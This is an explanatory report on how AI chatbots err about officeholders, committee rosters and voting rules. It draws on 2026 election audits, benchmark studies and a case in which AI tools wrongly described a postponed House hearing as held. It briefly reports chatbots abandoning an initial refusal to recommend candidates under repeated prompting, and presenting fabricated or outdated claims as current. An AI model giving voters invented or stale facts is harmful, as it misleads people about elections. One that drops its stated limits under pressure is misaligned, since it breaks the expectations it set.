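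One way search can still fail is that the model overrides a correct page. The page and the model's weights both affect the probability of each name it writes. A name that appears clearly on the page usually becomes very probable, but an old name that appeared in years of training text can still be more probable, especially if the page is long or the search also returned pages that agree with the model's memory. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Xie and colleagues found that earlier models readily followed a coherent text that contradicted their memory, but when given texts on both sides, they tended to follow the one that matched it. Phan and Nguyen's Vietnamese results fit this pattern, since some models returned to the old map after a search found both old and new pages.

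A search for the committee's chair could easily return a mix of outdated and current results. If three news articles from 2024 name Green and the current roster names Garbarino, most of the results point to the wrong person, as does the memory of a model that learned mostly from text about Green.

The opposite mistake is to let an outdated page override newer knowledge. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Benchmarks Age*, a study of old benchmarks. They took five popular question sets released between 2017 and 2023, picked out the questions whose answers can change, and searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. One benchmark still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India now has more people.

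In four of the five benchmarks, the answer key was out of date for 24–37% of the questions whose answers change over time, so a model can be marked wrong for giving the current answer. This happened to GPT-4o mini on 24% of such questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. They make up only about a tenth of that benchmark, so the effect on the total score is about 2.5 percentage points.

The paper reports that 64% of the answers in the fifth benchmark, BoolQ, had changed, but this can't be right. GPT-4o mini's answers matched the current ones on 77.8% of the questions and the old ones on 73.3%. Those figures add up to 151%, so at least 51% of the questions must have the same answer in both sets, and at most 49% can have changed.

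BoolQ was useful for another experiment because its yes-or-no questions come with a passage of text, which is often outdated. Jiang and colleagues asked eight models about 450 questions whose answers can change, with and without the passage. They then subtracted the share of answers that matched the old answer key from the share that matched the current facts. A positive number means the model's answers matched the current facts more often than the old key.

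| Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | +4.9 | −15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.7 | −13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 | −14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.7 | −12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | −7.8 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.2 | −16.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | −11.8 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12.4 | −21.3 |

All four models that had given more current answers than old ones gave more old ones after reading the passage. An answer that switches from current to old counts twice in the score, because it lowers the share of current answers and raises the share of old ones. GPT-4o mini's 19-point drop therefore corresponds to switched answers on about 44 of the 450 questions.

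These models date from 2023 and 2024 and most are small, so newer ones may be better at resisting the passage. The experiment also gave them little reason to resist it, since the prompt contained a question and a passage with no date on either. A person given the same prompt would probably answer from the passage too. Relying on supplied text also allows a model to correct an outdated memory through search, but the model needs some way to tell which text is newer, which an undated page doesn't provide.

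### When the search does not find the answer

After each search, the model has to judge whether the text it found is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the model can search again, abstain or guess.

Researchers who build search systems often add a separate step to judge whether the system has found enough information. Jiang and colleagues' system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for each and extracts relevant facts. Another model then decides whether those facts are sufficient. If they aren't, that model must explain why and write a better query. The system can repeat the search up to 15 times.

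The instructions for this check are surprisingly lenient for a system meant to find current facts. They tell the model to accept evidence that gives a reasonable answer even if it is not the most recent, and to reject old evidence only if it is "outdated by more than a decade without mention". A committee roster from 2021 could therefore be used to answer a question asked in 2026, and some of the "current" answers in the study may be old. Three reviewers checked 105 of the system's answers and rated 89.5% of them accurate, with only moderate agreement. The paper says in one place that they judged whether answers reflected the evidence and in another that they judged whether answers were correct, so it isn't clear that they would have caught an outdated answer that matched an old page.

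The FACTS results indicate how often models abstain when a search fails. The search test has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory, and the memory test has 2,104 questions whose answers are on Wikipedia. For both tests, FACTS reports how often each model was right and how often it did not attempt an answer. The other columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Correct with search | Wrong with search | Abstained with search | Abstentions as a share of failures, search test | Abstentions as a share of failures, memory test |
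|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 41% | 30% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 63% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% | 10% | 8% |

When Claude 4.5 Opus failed to give the right answer using search, it abstained 63% of the time, compared with 20% when it failed from memory. Abstentions made up a larger share of failures with search for all 15 models tested except GPT-5 mini, possibly because an unsuccessful search leaves evidence in the model's input, such as a page of irrelevant results, that a gap in memory does not. The two tests use different questions, which could also account for some of the difference.

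The models also varied widely. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini gave a similar number of correct answers, but GPT-4.1 gave more than three times as many wrong ones because it rarely abstained.

These results apply to cases where the answer is hard to find. Cheng and colleagues removed questions whose answers were likely to change within five years, so their test includes few cases where an old page gives a clear but outdated answer. For questions about rosters, outdated answers are probably a more common problem than hard-to-find ones. A search for the Homeland Security Committee will nearly always return a list of names, so a model that abstains only when it finds nothing will rarely abstain, even if the list is out of date.

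### Does memory still matter?

If an assistant can look everything up, its parametric memory is close to irrelevant for short questions with one answer. The 15 models' scores ranged from 16% to 76% on the FACTS memory test and from 60% to 84% on the search test. GPT-5 mini scored 16% from memory but 68% with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest score on the memory test but ranked thirteenth on the search test.

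Across all 15 models, the correlation between the scores from memory and the scores with search is about 0.5, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on both tests, it falls to about 0.3. How well a model answers from memory therefore only weakly predicts how well it answers with search. The search test may make this relationship look weaker than it is, because the researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly from memory.

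Memory matters more in longer answers because a model cannot look up every statement it makes. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5-thinking's responses averaged 7.2 correct claims each. The models in FACTS needed three to five searches to find the short answer to one hard question. At that rate, checking every claim in a typical response would take 20 to 40 searches. One good page can support many claims, as a roster does for 33 names. But if someone asks for the members and a sentence about each, the assistant may take the names from the roster and write the sentences from memory. The answer would then combine a current list with outdated descriptions under the same citation.

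Memory also determines what the model searches for. A model that never learned that Garbarino replaced Green has no reason to search for Garbarino, and may stop after finding a page that confirms Green. If it has stored a plausible list of members, it may search for only one or two of the names. That could show that one of them has left, but not that someone new has joined.

What a model learned in training can also help it reject an outdated page. The archived roster of the 117th Congress shows a Democratic majority in the House, but Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023. A model that has learned this can tell that the page is old from the party totals alone. In February 2027, a model with a training cutoff of June 2026 could still rule out that page if its prompt gave the date, because the page covers a Congress that ended in January 2023. It would have more trouble with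 an undated page from early 2026, because most of the names would match what it had learned.

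## How accurate are chatbots on elections and officeholders in large tests?

In the months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, news organizations and nonprofits tested the chatbots that voters use. The published failure rates ranged from 0% to 90%, partly because the testers counted different things as failures. Most of the chatbots could search the web, so a wrong answer might come from the model's memory, a poor search or a bad page.

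### Finding the right House district

The Washington Post asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI Mode, Perplexity and Alexa+, to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 of these guides. The chatbots omitted the address's congressional district 48% of the time, although every voter had a House race on the ballot. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time.

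52% of the guides named a district, and 22% of those named the wrong one. So about 11% of all guides gave the wrong district, 41% gave the right one and 48% gave none.

These averages combine chatbots that behaved very differently. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong most often, each for more than a fifth of addresses. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. To see how much this affects a ranking, suppose two chatbots each receive 100 addresses.

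| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right district | 73 | 8 |
| Wrong district | 22 | 4 |
| No district | 5 | 88 |
| Wrong, as a share of all guides | 22% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of districts named | 23% | 33% |
| Right, as a share of all guides | 73% | 8% |

B looks far safer on the first percentage and worse on the other two because abstaining makes its error rate look good and its usefulness look poor. Which chatbot is better for a voter depends on what B does instead of naming a district. A link to an official lookup tool would be a good answer, but a guide that omits the House race without notice would not.

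News coverage can also confuse abstentions with errors. The summary line of *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 48% as the highest rate at which chatbots got basic information wrong, but that figure is the share of guides with no district. Chatbots can also abstain too rarely. In a 2025 audit of how chatbots handle false claims in the news, NewsGuard found that they answered every prompt and were wrong 35% of the time. A year earlier, they had often declined to answer.

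The sample of addresses limits what can be concluded about voters from the Post's figures. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so a total of 3,000-odd guides suggests roughly one per county. If so, each chatbot received different addresses, and some may have had harder ones. Sampling by county also gives rural areas much more weight than their share of voters. Many rural counties lie entirely within one district, while a large city can contain several, so the error rate for a typical voter could be higher than the Post's figures.

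Most guides warned of possible mistakes or pointed to official tools, often below a long, partly wrong answer. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. Google said that AI Mode automatically checks its claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and Anthropic said it had strengthened its safeguards. Both also cited a new partnership that supplies official voting information. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, did not respond.

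### Voting rules in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, tested whether chatbots could explain how to vote. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Fifteen of the 20 were questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether they can vote by mail. The other five contained a false or misleading claim. The models could search the web for every question.

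For each ordinary question, the researchers first wrote a full answer from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model flagged possible problems in each response, and seven analysts then graded the responses by hand. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. ISD's headline figure of 29% covers the last three groups, but only the last two, 12% in total, contained wrong information.

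| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

About two thirds of the drop in Spanish came from incomplete or unclear answers. The models often gave the correct core rule but left out a deadline or an exception. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

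These were the models people could use for free, which were not always a company's best. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was weaker than Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on AA-Omniscience the same month.

Some responses cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of these responses were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. This fits the first step described in the previous section, where a model answers from memory when it should have searched. But it doesn't prove that explanation, because the models may have searched less often on particular kinds of question.

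The wording of a question also affected the answers. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Among 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. The models could evidently find the exception but often left it out when the question didn't ask about it.

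The state results suggest two causes of error. In Arizona, no model was accurate and complete more than 70% of the time, and the gap between the best and worst was only 23 points. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests the information was available and some models used it better than others.

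The models did better against false claims, refuting them in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones. They did best on specific, widely reported claims of past fraud, perhaps because journalists had already published many fact-checks of them, whereas a change to an obscure deadline gets much less coverage.

The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so 12% is probably too high an estimate for the whole country. They also asked each question only once, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

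### Does the developer interface change the answers?

The consulting firm Dewey Square Group did a similar study, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), of seven products, namely ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

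Bot Mutiny reports that the rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If each product received the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

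Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a company's own website can add a system prompt, filters and election notices that the API lacks. De la Fuente and colleagues, who accessed five of their six models through APIs, list this as a limitation. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports a similar warning from researchers who ran a 2024 test of election answers.

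IFPG's comparison would largely answer the objection, but it was internal, so outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough it was. The Post's test offers some independent evidence. Schaul and Duncan seem to have used the consumer version of Claude, since they describe a link to official information that it shows below its answers. Claude still named the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses, so the interface is unlikely to explain all of its errors.

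NPR also ran its own experiment to test whether chatbots recommend candidates, using three invented New York voters and five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI said the prompts were meant to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists followed the criteria in the prompts, and that it had since updated Claude's default instructions.

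### Lists of candidates

The nonprofit States United came closest to asking a roster question in *AI and Elections* (2026), which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on common voter questions, including who was running for particular state offices. In autumn 2025, researchers collected 497 responses across six states and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 more, mostly about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no factual errors.

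That improvement comes partly from a change in format. Around 2 February, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. The researchers used two Google set-ups, and all 79 responses from one were lists of links, as were many from the other. Such a list contains almost no claims that could be wrong, so at least a fifth of the 402 responses had little chance of counting as errors.

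The absence of errors also didn't mean that the answers were complete.

| Office | ChatGPT, incomplete lists | Google, incomplete lists |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

The chatbots named real candidates but left others out. In the terms used earlier for rosters, their lists had high precision and low coverage. The samples were small. The published percentages for governor are consistent with 16 of 18 lists being incomplete for ChatGPT and 4 of 9 for Google.

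Every list of candidates for Arizona governor was incomplete, compared with 78% of lists for Michigan and 44% for Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still filing. In answers about governor's races, ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, averaging more than five links to it per answer. Answers about candidates almost never linked to official state sites, even though those sites publish the filings.

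States United calls this a structural limitation, because chatbots search only occasionally while candidate lists keep changing. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a chatbot can run a new search for each question, and a state's filing page would have given it a current list. Failing to open the right page seems at least as likely a cause.

### Small errors in long answers

*Introducing NewsBench* tested how chatbots handle the news more generally. Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on subjects from elections to healthcare. AI judges graded the answers for accuracy, political neutrality and the quality of the sources cited. Forum AI had first adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

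About 30% of all responses contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best sources on average but one of the highest error rates. Because the judges disagree with experts one time in seven, a rate as low as ChatGPT's is quite uncertain, but the gap between ChatGPT and Claude is probably real.

*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports that nearly 36% of chatbot answers to election questions had a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

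The chatbots ranked very differently in a British test from the same spring. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* covers answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika gave on a single day before the Scottish election of May 2026. About 34% of the answers contained factual errors, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports that the test used 75 questions and that the error rate was 46% for ChatGPT and 9% for Grok.

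ChatGPT was the most accurate chatbot in Forum AI's test but was wrong nearly half the time in the Scottish test, while Grok went from last place to first. The gap between them in the Scottish test is too large to be chance, and the tests took place within months of each other, so the questions, product versions and grading must account for much of the difference between the results. A chatbot's rank in one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another subject.

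### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these tests asked each question once, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They scored accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

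Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

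This inconsistency limits what anyone can learn from asking a question once. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, someone who asks once has a one in five chance of getting a wrong answer, and a tester who asks once may record either a success or a failure. The variation largely averages out over hundreds of questions, so it has little effect on an overall error rate, but it can easily change the result for a single question, such as who sits on one committee.

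### Why the headline rates differ

| Test | When | What the chatbots had to answer | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | Common voter questions | A factual error | 0% |
| The Post (Schaul and Duncan) | Published October 2026 | The House district for an address | A wrong district | 11% |
| ISD (de la Fuente and colleagues), English | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
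| ISD, English | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | The same, or an incomplete answer | 29% |
| IFPG (Bot Mutiny) | October 2026 | Voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 14% |
| Demos | Spring 2026 | The Scottish election | A factual error | 34% |
| Forum AI (The Star) | Published May 2026 | Election news and politics | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Election news and politics | An error, bias or a poor source | 90% |

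Different definitions of failure explain some of the largest gaps between reported rates. ISD's failure rate more than doubles when incomplete answers are included, and Forum AI's rises from 36% to 90% when bias and poor sources are included. If States United had counted incomplete lists as errors, ChatGPT's error rate on governors' races would have been 89% rather than zero.

The choice of questions can have a similar effect within a single study. IFPG's error rate was 13.9% for voting logistics but 5.1% across all its questions, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage.

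Longer answers, like longer rosters, also have more chances to include a mistake. A test that marks a whole answer wrong for one bad date will therefore find a much higher error rate than one that checks a single fact, even if the chatbot is equally reliable on each fact.

The studies tested different products at different times, which makes it hard to see a trend. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) found that a third of Bing Chat's answers about elections in Germany and Switzerland contained factual errors and 40% were evasive. Demos found nearly the same error rate in 2026, but it asked different questions and tested newer products, so the similar rates do not show that chatbots stopped improving. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that chatbots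 were becoming more accurate.

None of the rates in the table is compared with the accuracy of people using a search engine. In another test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked about three quarters of false stories. The education researcher Mike Caulfield said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a traditional search engine.

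### Outdated, fabricated or misattributed

In an earlier study, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One of the broadcasters, Germany's DW, found accuracy problems in 29% of the answers to its questions. Some answers still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over, or Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

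The table sorts some of the errors from these tests. An error counts as misattributed if the chatbot attached a real name or quote to the wrong person or office.

| Kind | The chatbot's answer | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Steny Hoyer is running for re-election in Maryland (Google AI Mode) | Hoyer announced in January 2026 that he would retire |
| Outdated | Arizona voters have five business days to fix a mismatched signature (five of ISD's six models) | They have five calendar days in 2026 |
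| Outdated | Olaf Scholz is chancellor (DW's test) | Friedrich Merz had taken office |
| Fabricated | Election Day is 4 November 2026 (Muse Spark) | It was 3 November |
| Fabricated | An expenses scandal (Demos' test) | The scandal never happened |
| Misattributed | Curt Meier and Ana Cordova are running for the US Senate in Wyoming (Claude) | They were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction |
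| Misattributed | Two quotes about campaign strategy from Representative Raúl Grijalva (Claude) | NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva, and Raúl Grijalva had died months earlier |

Misattributions are fabrications by the definition used so far, because they were never true, but they are worth separating because they are harder to notice. Someone who looks up Curt Meier will find a real candidate on the Wyoming ballot and may not check which office he is seeking. The shared surname in the Grijalva case can cause the same confusion as that of the Greens on the Homeland Security Committee.

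Only ISD counted outdated answers separately. In English, they made up about half of the wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave more than half of these outdated answers, and it described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses across both languages. About 3% of the other five models' English answers were outdated.

The cause of other errors is hard to identify from the answer alone. ChatGPT listed a 2026 US Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. The Post called the race invented in its headline, but Missouri did elect a senator in 2024, so ChatGPT may have used an old web page or old training data. Some of the wrong House districts may also have been correct before several states, including Texas and California, adopted new congressional maps in 2025.

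### What this means for a committee roster

No organization appears to have published a test of chatbots on congressional committee rosters, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot would get a roster wrong.

The Post's district test is a poor guide to how accurately chatbots name officeholders, because it required matching an address to a map. ISD's and IFPG's questions were mostly about rules, where the most likely error is leaving out an exception. The EBU study included questions about who holds a post, and some of the answers were outdated. Similar errors are likely soon after a committee changes its chair. However, the study covered models from 2025, and each post it asked about has only one holder.

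States United's candidate lists are the best match for a committee roster, since a correct answer had to include several names and the usual failure was leaving some out. The roster is harder in that it is longer, with 33 members on the Homeland Security Committee in late April 2026 compared with at least nine declared candidates in Arizona's race for governor. But the committee's membership was more stable, which makes it easier to get right. It had the same 32 members from 5 January until late March 2026, while new candidates were filing in Arizona during the test. A single official page can also list every member, and a chatbot that opens a current copy should do much better than ChatGPT did on candidates.

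It may be less likely to open it, though. Before an election, companies add safeguards and links for voters, and journalists and officials publish a lot about how to vote. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to less visible parts of government, which get less coverage. Junior seats on a House committee fit that description.

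## What happens when the public record is late, wrong or hard for machines to read?

A chatbot can search and still be wrong because the official pages it reads are out of date. This happened in July 2026 with a congressional hearing about public access to congressional information.

### A hearing that did not take place

The Committee on House Administration's *Modernizing Public Access to Legislative Data and Information* (2026) gives the original time of a subcommittee hearing as 2 p.m. on Wednesday 1 July. The day before, the House cancelled votes, members left Washington and the subcommittee postponed the hearing. Marci Harris, a former congressional staffer who runs the legislative technology group POPVOX Foundation, looked for the video at the end of 1 July. She recounts in *When Congress Hallucinates* that Google's AI answer described the hearing in the past tense, named witnesses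 and linked to a video that did not exist. A second AI tool with live web access also answered that the hearing had taken place.

The sources available to both tools disagreed.

| Source | What it showed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's website | The hearing on its original date, with a link that led to an error page | Still there on 7 July |
| C-SPAN, a channel that broadcasts Congress | A page titled "Library of Congress Adviser Testifies", with no sign of a postponement | Published automatically on 30 June, unchanged nearly a week later |
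| House Committee Repository | A PDF labelled "POSTPONED NOTICE", behind a "view more" link | 5:02 p.m. on 30 June |
| House Committee Repository | An explanation on the page itself | Some hours later, apparently on the evening of 1 July |
| Congress.gov | A small tag marking the postponement | Around the same time as the explanation |

The Clerk's staff had therefore recorded the postponement promptly, but in a place few people would look. House rules require a week's public notice of a hearing, and this one got nine days. The notice, testimony, witness biographies and disclosure forms left plenty of text online about a hearing on 1 July, while the postponement at first added only one PDF.

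Harris originally wrote that the Repository's data file for the meeting had no web address. Daniel Schuman, who directs the American Governance Institute and has long campaigned for better committee data, pointed out that the file did have a direct address. The change was also available through the Congress.gov API, which lets software request the site's data. Harris accepted this but replied that the address was not on the page. To reach the file, someone had to either guess the filename or press a button that works only in a live browser session. The API requires registered credentials, which she said Google's AI, C-SPAN's system and consumer chatbots were not using.

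Schuman's correction means that developers share some of the responsibility. The House had published the right answer in a form that software can read, and a company the size of Google could register for access. But a chatbot doing an ordinary web search had no obvious way to reach it.

Sources also disagreed about the new date. The API and the schedule of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) both listed Tuesday 21 July. But First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, a newsletter article on Congress, reports that the subcommittee met on a Wednesday, and Govly's *Modernizing Public Access to Legislative Data and Information* (2026) dates the meeting to 22 July. A chatbot that relied on the House's schedule could have got the date wrong again.

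### Was this the model's mistake?

Harris argues that the AI did not hallucinate. Both tools cited reputable sources, and better models cannot correct a mistake in the official record. In her account, the committee's website listed the hearing as having happened, and C-SPAN reported that witnesses had testified.

The pages support less than that. The committee's announcement says that the subcommittee "will hold" a hearing, and C-SPAN published its page a day before the scheduled time, so neither shows that the hearing took place. A careful reader could also have noticed that there was no video. The tools seem to have inferred that the hearing happened because it had been announced and its date had passed. In HalluHard's terms, this is a content failure, because the sources were real but did not support the claim.

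The inference was a reasonable guess, since scheduled hearings usually go ahead. On the day of a hearing, a missing video is only weak evidence that it did not happen, because videos of real hearings can be hard to find. When this hearing finally took place, the First Branch Forecast writer had trouble finding the livestream link. Charlie Amiot, an experienced government information researcher, looked on the committee's YouTube channel instead and transcribed nine clips, all showing the chair's questions. By 7 July, however, the missing video was much stronger evidence.

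Both the record and the models contributed to the error. Even without the hidden PDF, both tools could have used the available pages to answer that the subcommittee had scheduled the hearing for 1 July, and that they had found nothing to confirm it had met. The claim that witnesses testified on 1 July was never true, so it counts as a fabrication even though it came from real documents.

A model can make the same mistake about a committee roster. A news article published the evening before the House elected Andrew Garbarino chair of the Homeland Security Committee is evidence that his party had picked him, but not that he was already chair. If the House had delayed the vote, a model that treated the party's choice as final would have been wrong.

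### When poor pages fill the gap

Chatbots can also use unofficial pages instead of official ones. In the Washington Post's test of voter guides, ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. Schaul and Duncan traced the error to myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, Kevin Cronin, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had used the site and corrected the page.

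ChatGPT's error was choosing this page as its source. It reported the page accurately, so checking the claim against the page would not have revealed the error.

*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes a larger and more influential site, the Ballot Brief. Ben Torres Ezrick built it by sending AI agents across the web to compile profiles of candidates, and he hoped both people and chatbots would use it. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%.

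The Post found many mistakes on the site. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the claim. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and listed several House members with the wrong committee jobs, so a chatbot could give an incorrect roster and cite the site as its source. Ezrick said he strives for accuracy and changed how the site works after the Post showed him its findings.

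The Ballot Brief was one of three small, mostly AI-built sites that chatbots often used. The founder of another, Smarter.Vote, said AI bots had cited it 1.7 million times, and he thinks this is because the site cites its own sources. Such sites also make it easier to answer a request for every race on a ballot and every candidate's positions, because they collect information that is otherwise spread across dozens of official pages.

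Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, found that 16% of the sources chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-made. If one of these sources copies an error from another AI-made page, a chatbot that compares the two will find that they agree. The error will then look better supported than it is, because the two pages amount to one source.

In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) worries about reference sites built to influence chatbots rather than serve human readers. The Post's examples are careless errors, but someone could plant false information by the same route.

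Developers can change which sources their products use. After the Post shared its results with OpenAI, the share of ChatGPT answers that cited the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4%. Claude first relied on established guides from nonprofits, but began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round of tests. Anthropic did not explain why.

Chatbots sometimes can't reach better sources. Two researchers found that Ballotpedia had been blocking ChatGPT. Its chief executive blamed faulty security settings and said the site had lifted the block in October. On 16 June 2026, growing traffic from AI bots caused Congress.gov to start crashing, according to First Branch Forecast. The Library of Congress, which runs the site, began requiring visitors to prove they were human, and 98% of the traffic disappeared. This kept the site working for people but also blocked software searching for an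 authoritative source.

De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials and civil society groups to keep their pages current and open to the programs that collect text for AI models. The Congress.gov crash shows that this also takes server capacity, which costs money.

### What a dated record adds

A web page or PDF usually shows a roster as of its last update. A structured record stores each membership as a separate entry, with labelled fields that software can read. The table below records memberships this way for four people who have sat on the Committee on Homeland Security.

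| Member | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Green | 6 January 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | 14 January 2025 | 5 January 2026 |
| Robert Garcia | 11 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| Al Green | 20 May 2025 | |

To find the members on a given day, a program selects everyone who had joined by then and had not yet left. For 1 June 2025 it returns all four names, and for 1 May 2026 only Al Green. The language model only has to request the right committee and date and copy the result, so it doesn't need to guess which of several undated pages is newest.

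A good record also needs an identifier for each person, because names can be ambiguous. It needs the date of the last check too, because otherwise a blank in the "Left" column could mean either that Al Green is still a member or that nobody has updated the entry.

Congress publishes some of its membership data in machine-readable form, including the Clerk's file of House members in XML, a text format with labelled fields. According to the Office of the Clerk's *User Guide and Data Dictionary*, the file includes a publication date, the number of the Congress and an ID for each member. A program can therefore reject a file from an earlier Congress, which is harder with an archived web page.

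Committee changes are harder to track. The Clerk publishes the list of committee assignments as a PDF and a spreadsheet, but each shows the assignments only at one point in time, as Derek Willis explains in *Call To Order* (2026). The changes are in House resolutions and resignation letters, which nobody designed for software to read. Resolutions usually leave out members' IDs, and they sometimes misspell names or omit the commas between them.

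Willis used Claude to help write a program that turns these documents into a dated record, which anyone can download. The program fetches the resolutions through the Congress.gov API and matches each name to an official ID. When two members with the same surname served at about the same time, Willis chooses between them by hand. The record covers House committees back to the 104th Congress, which began in 1995, and the program checks for changes every day.

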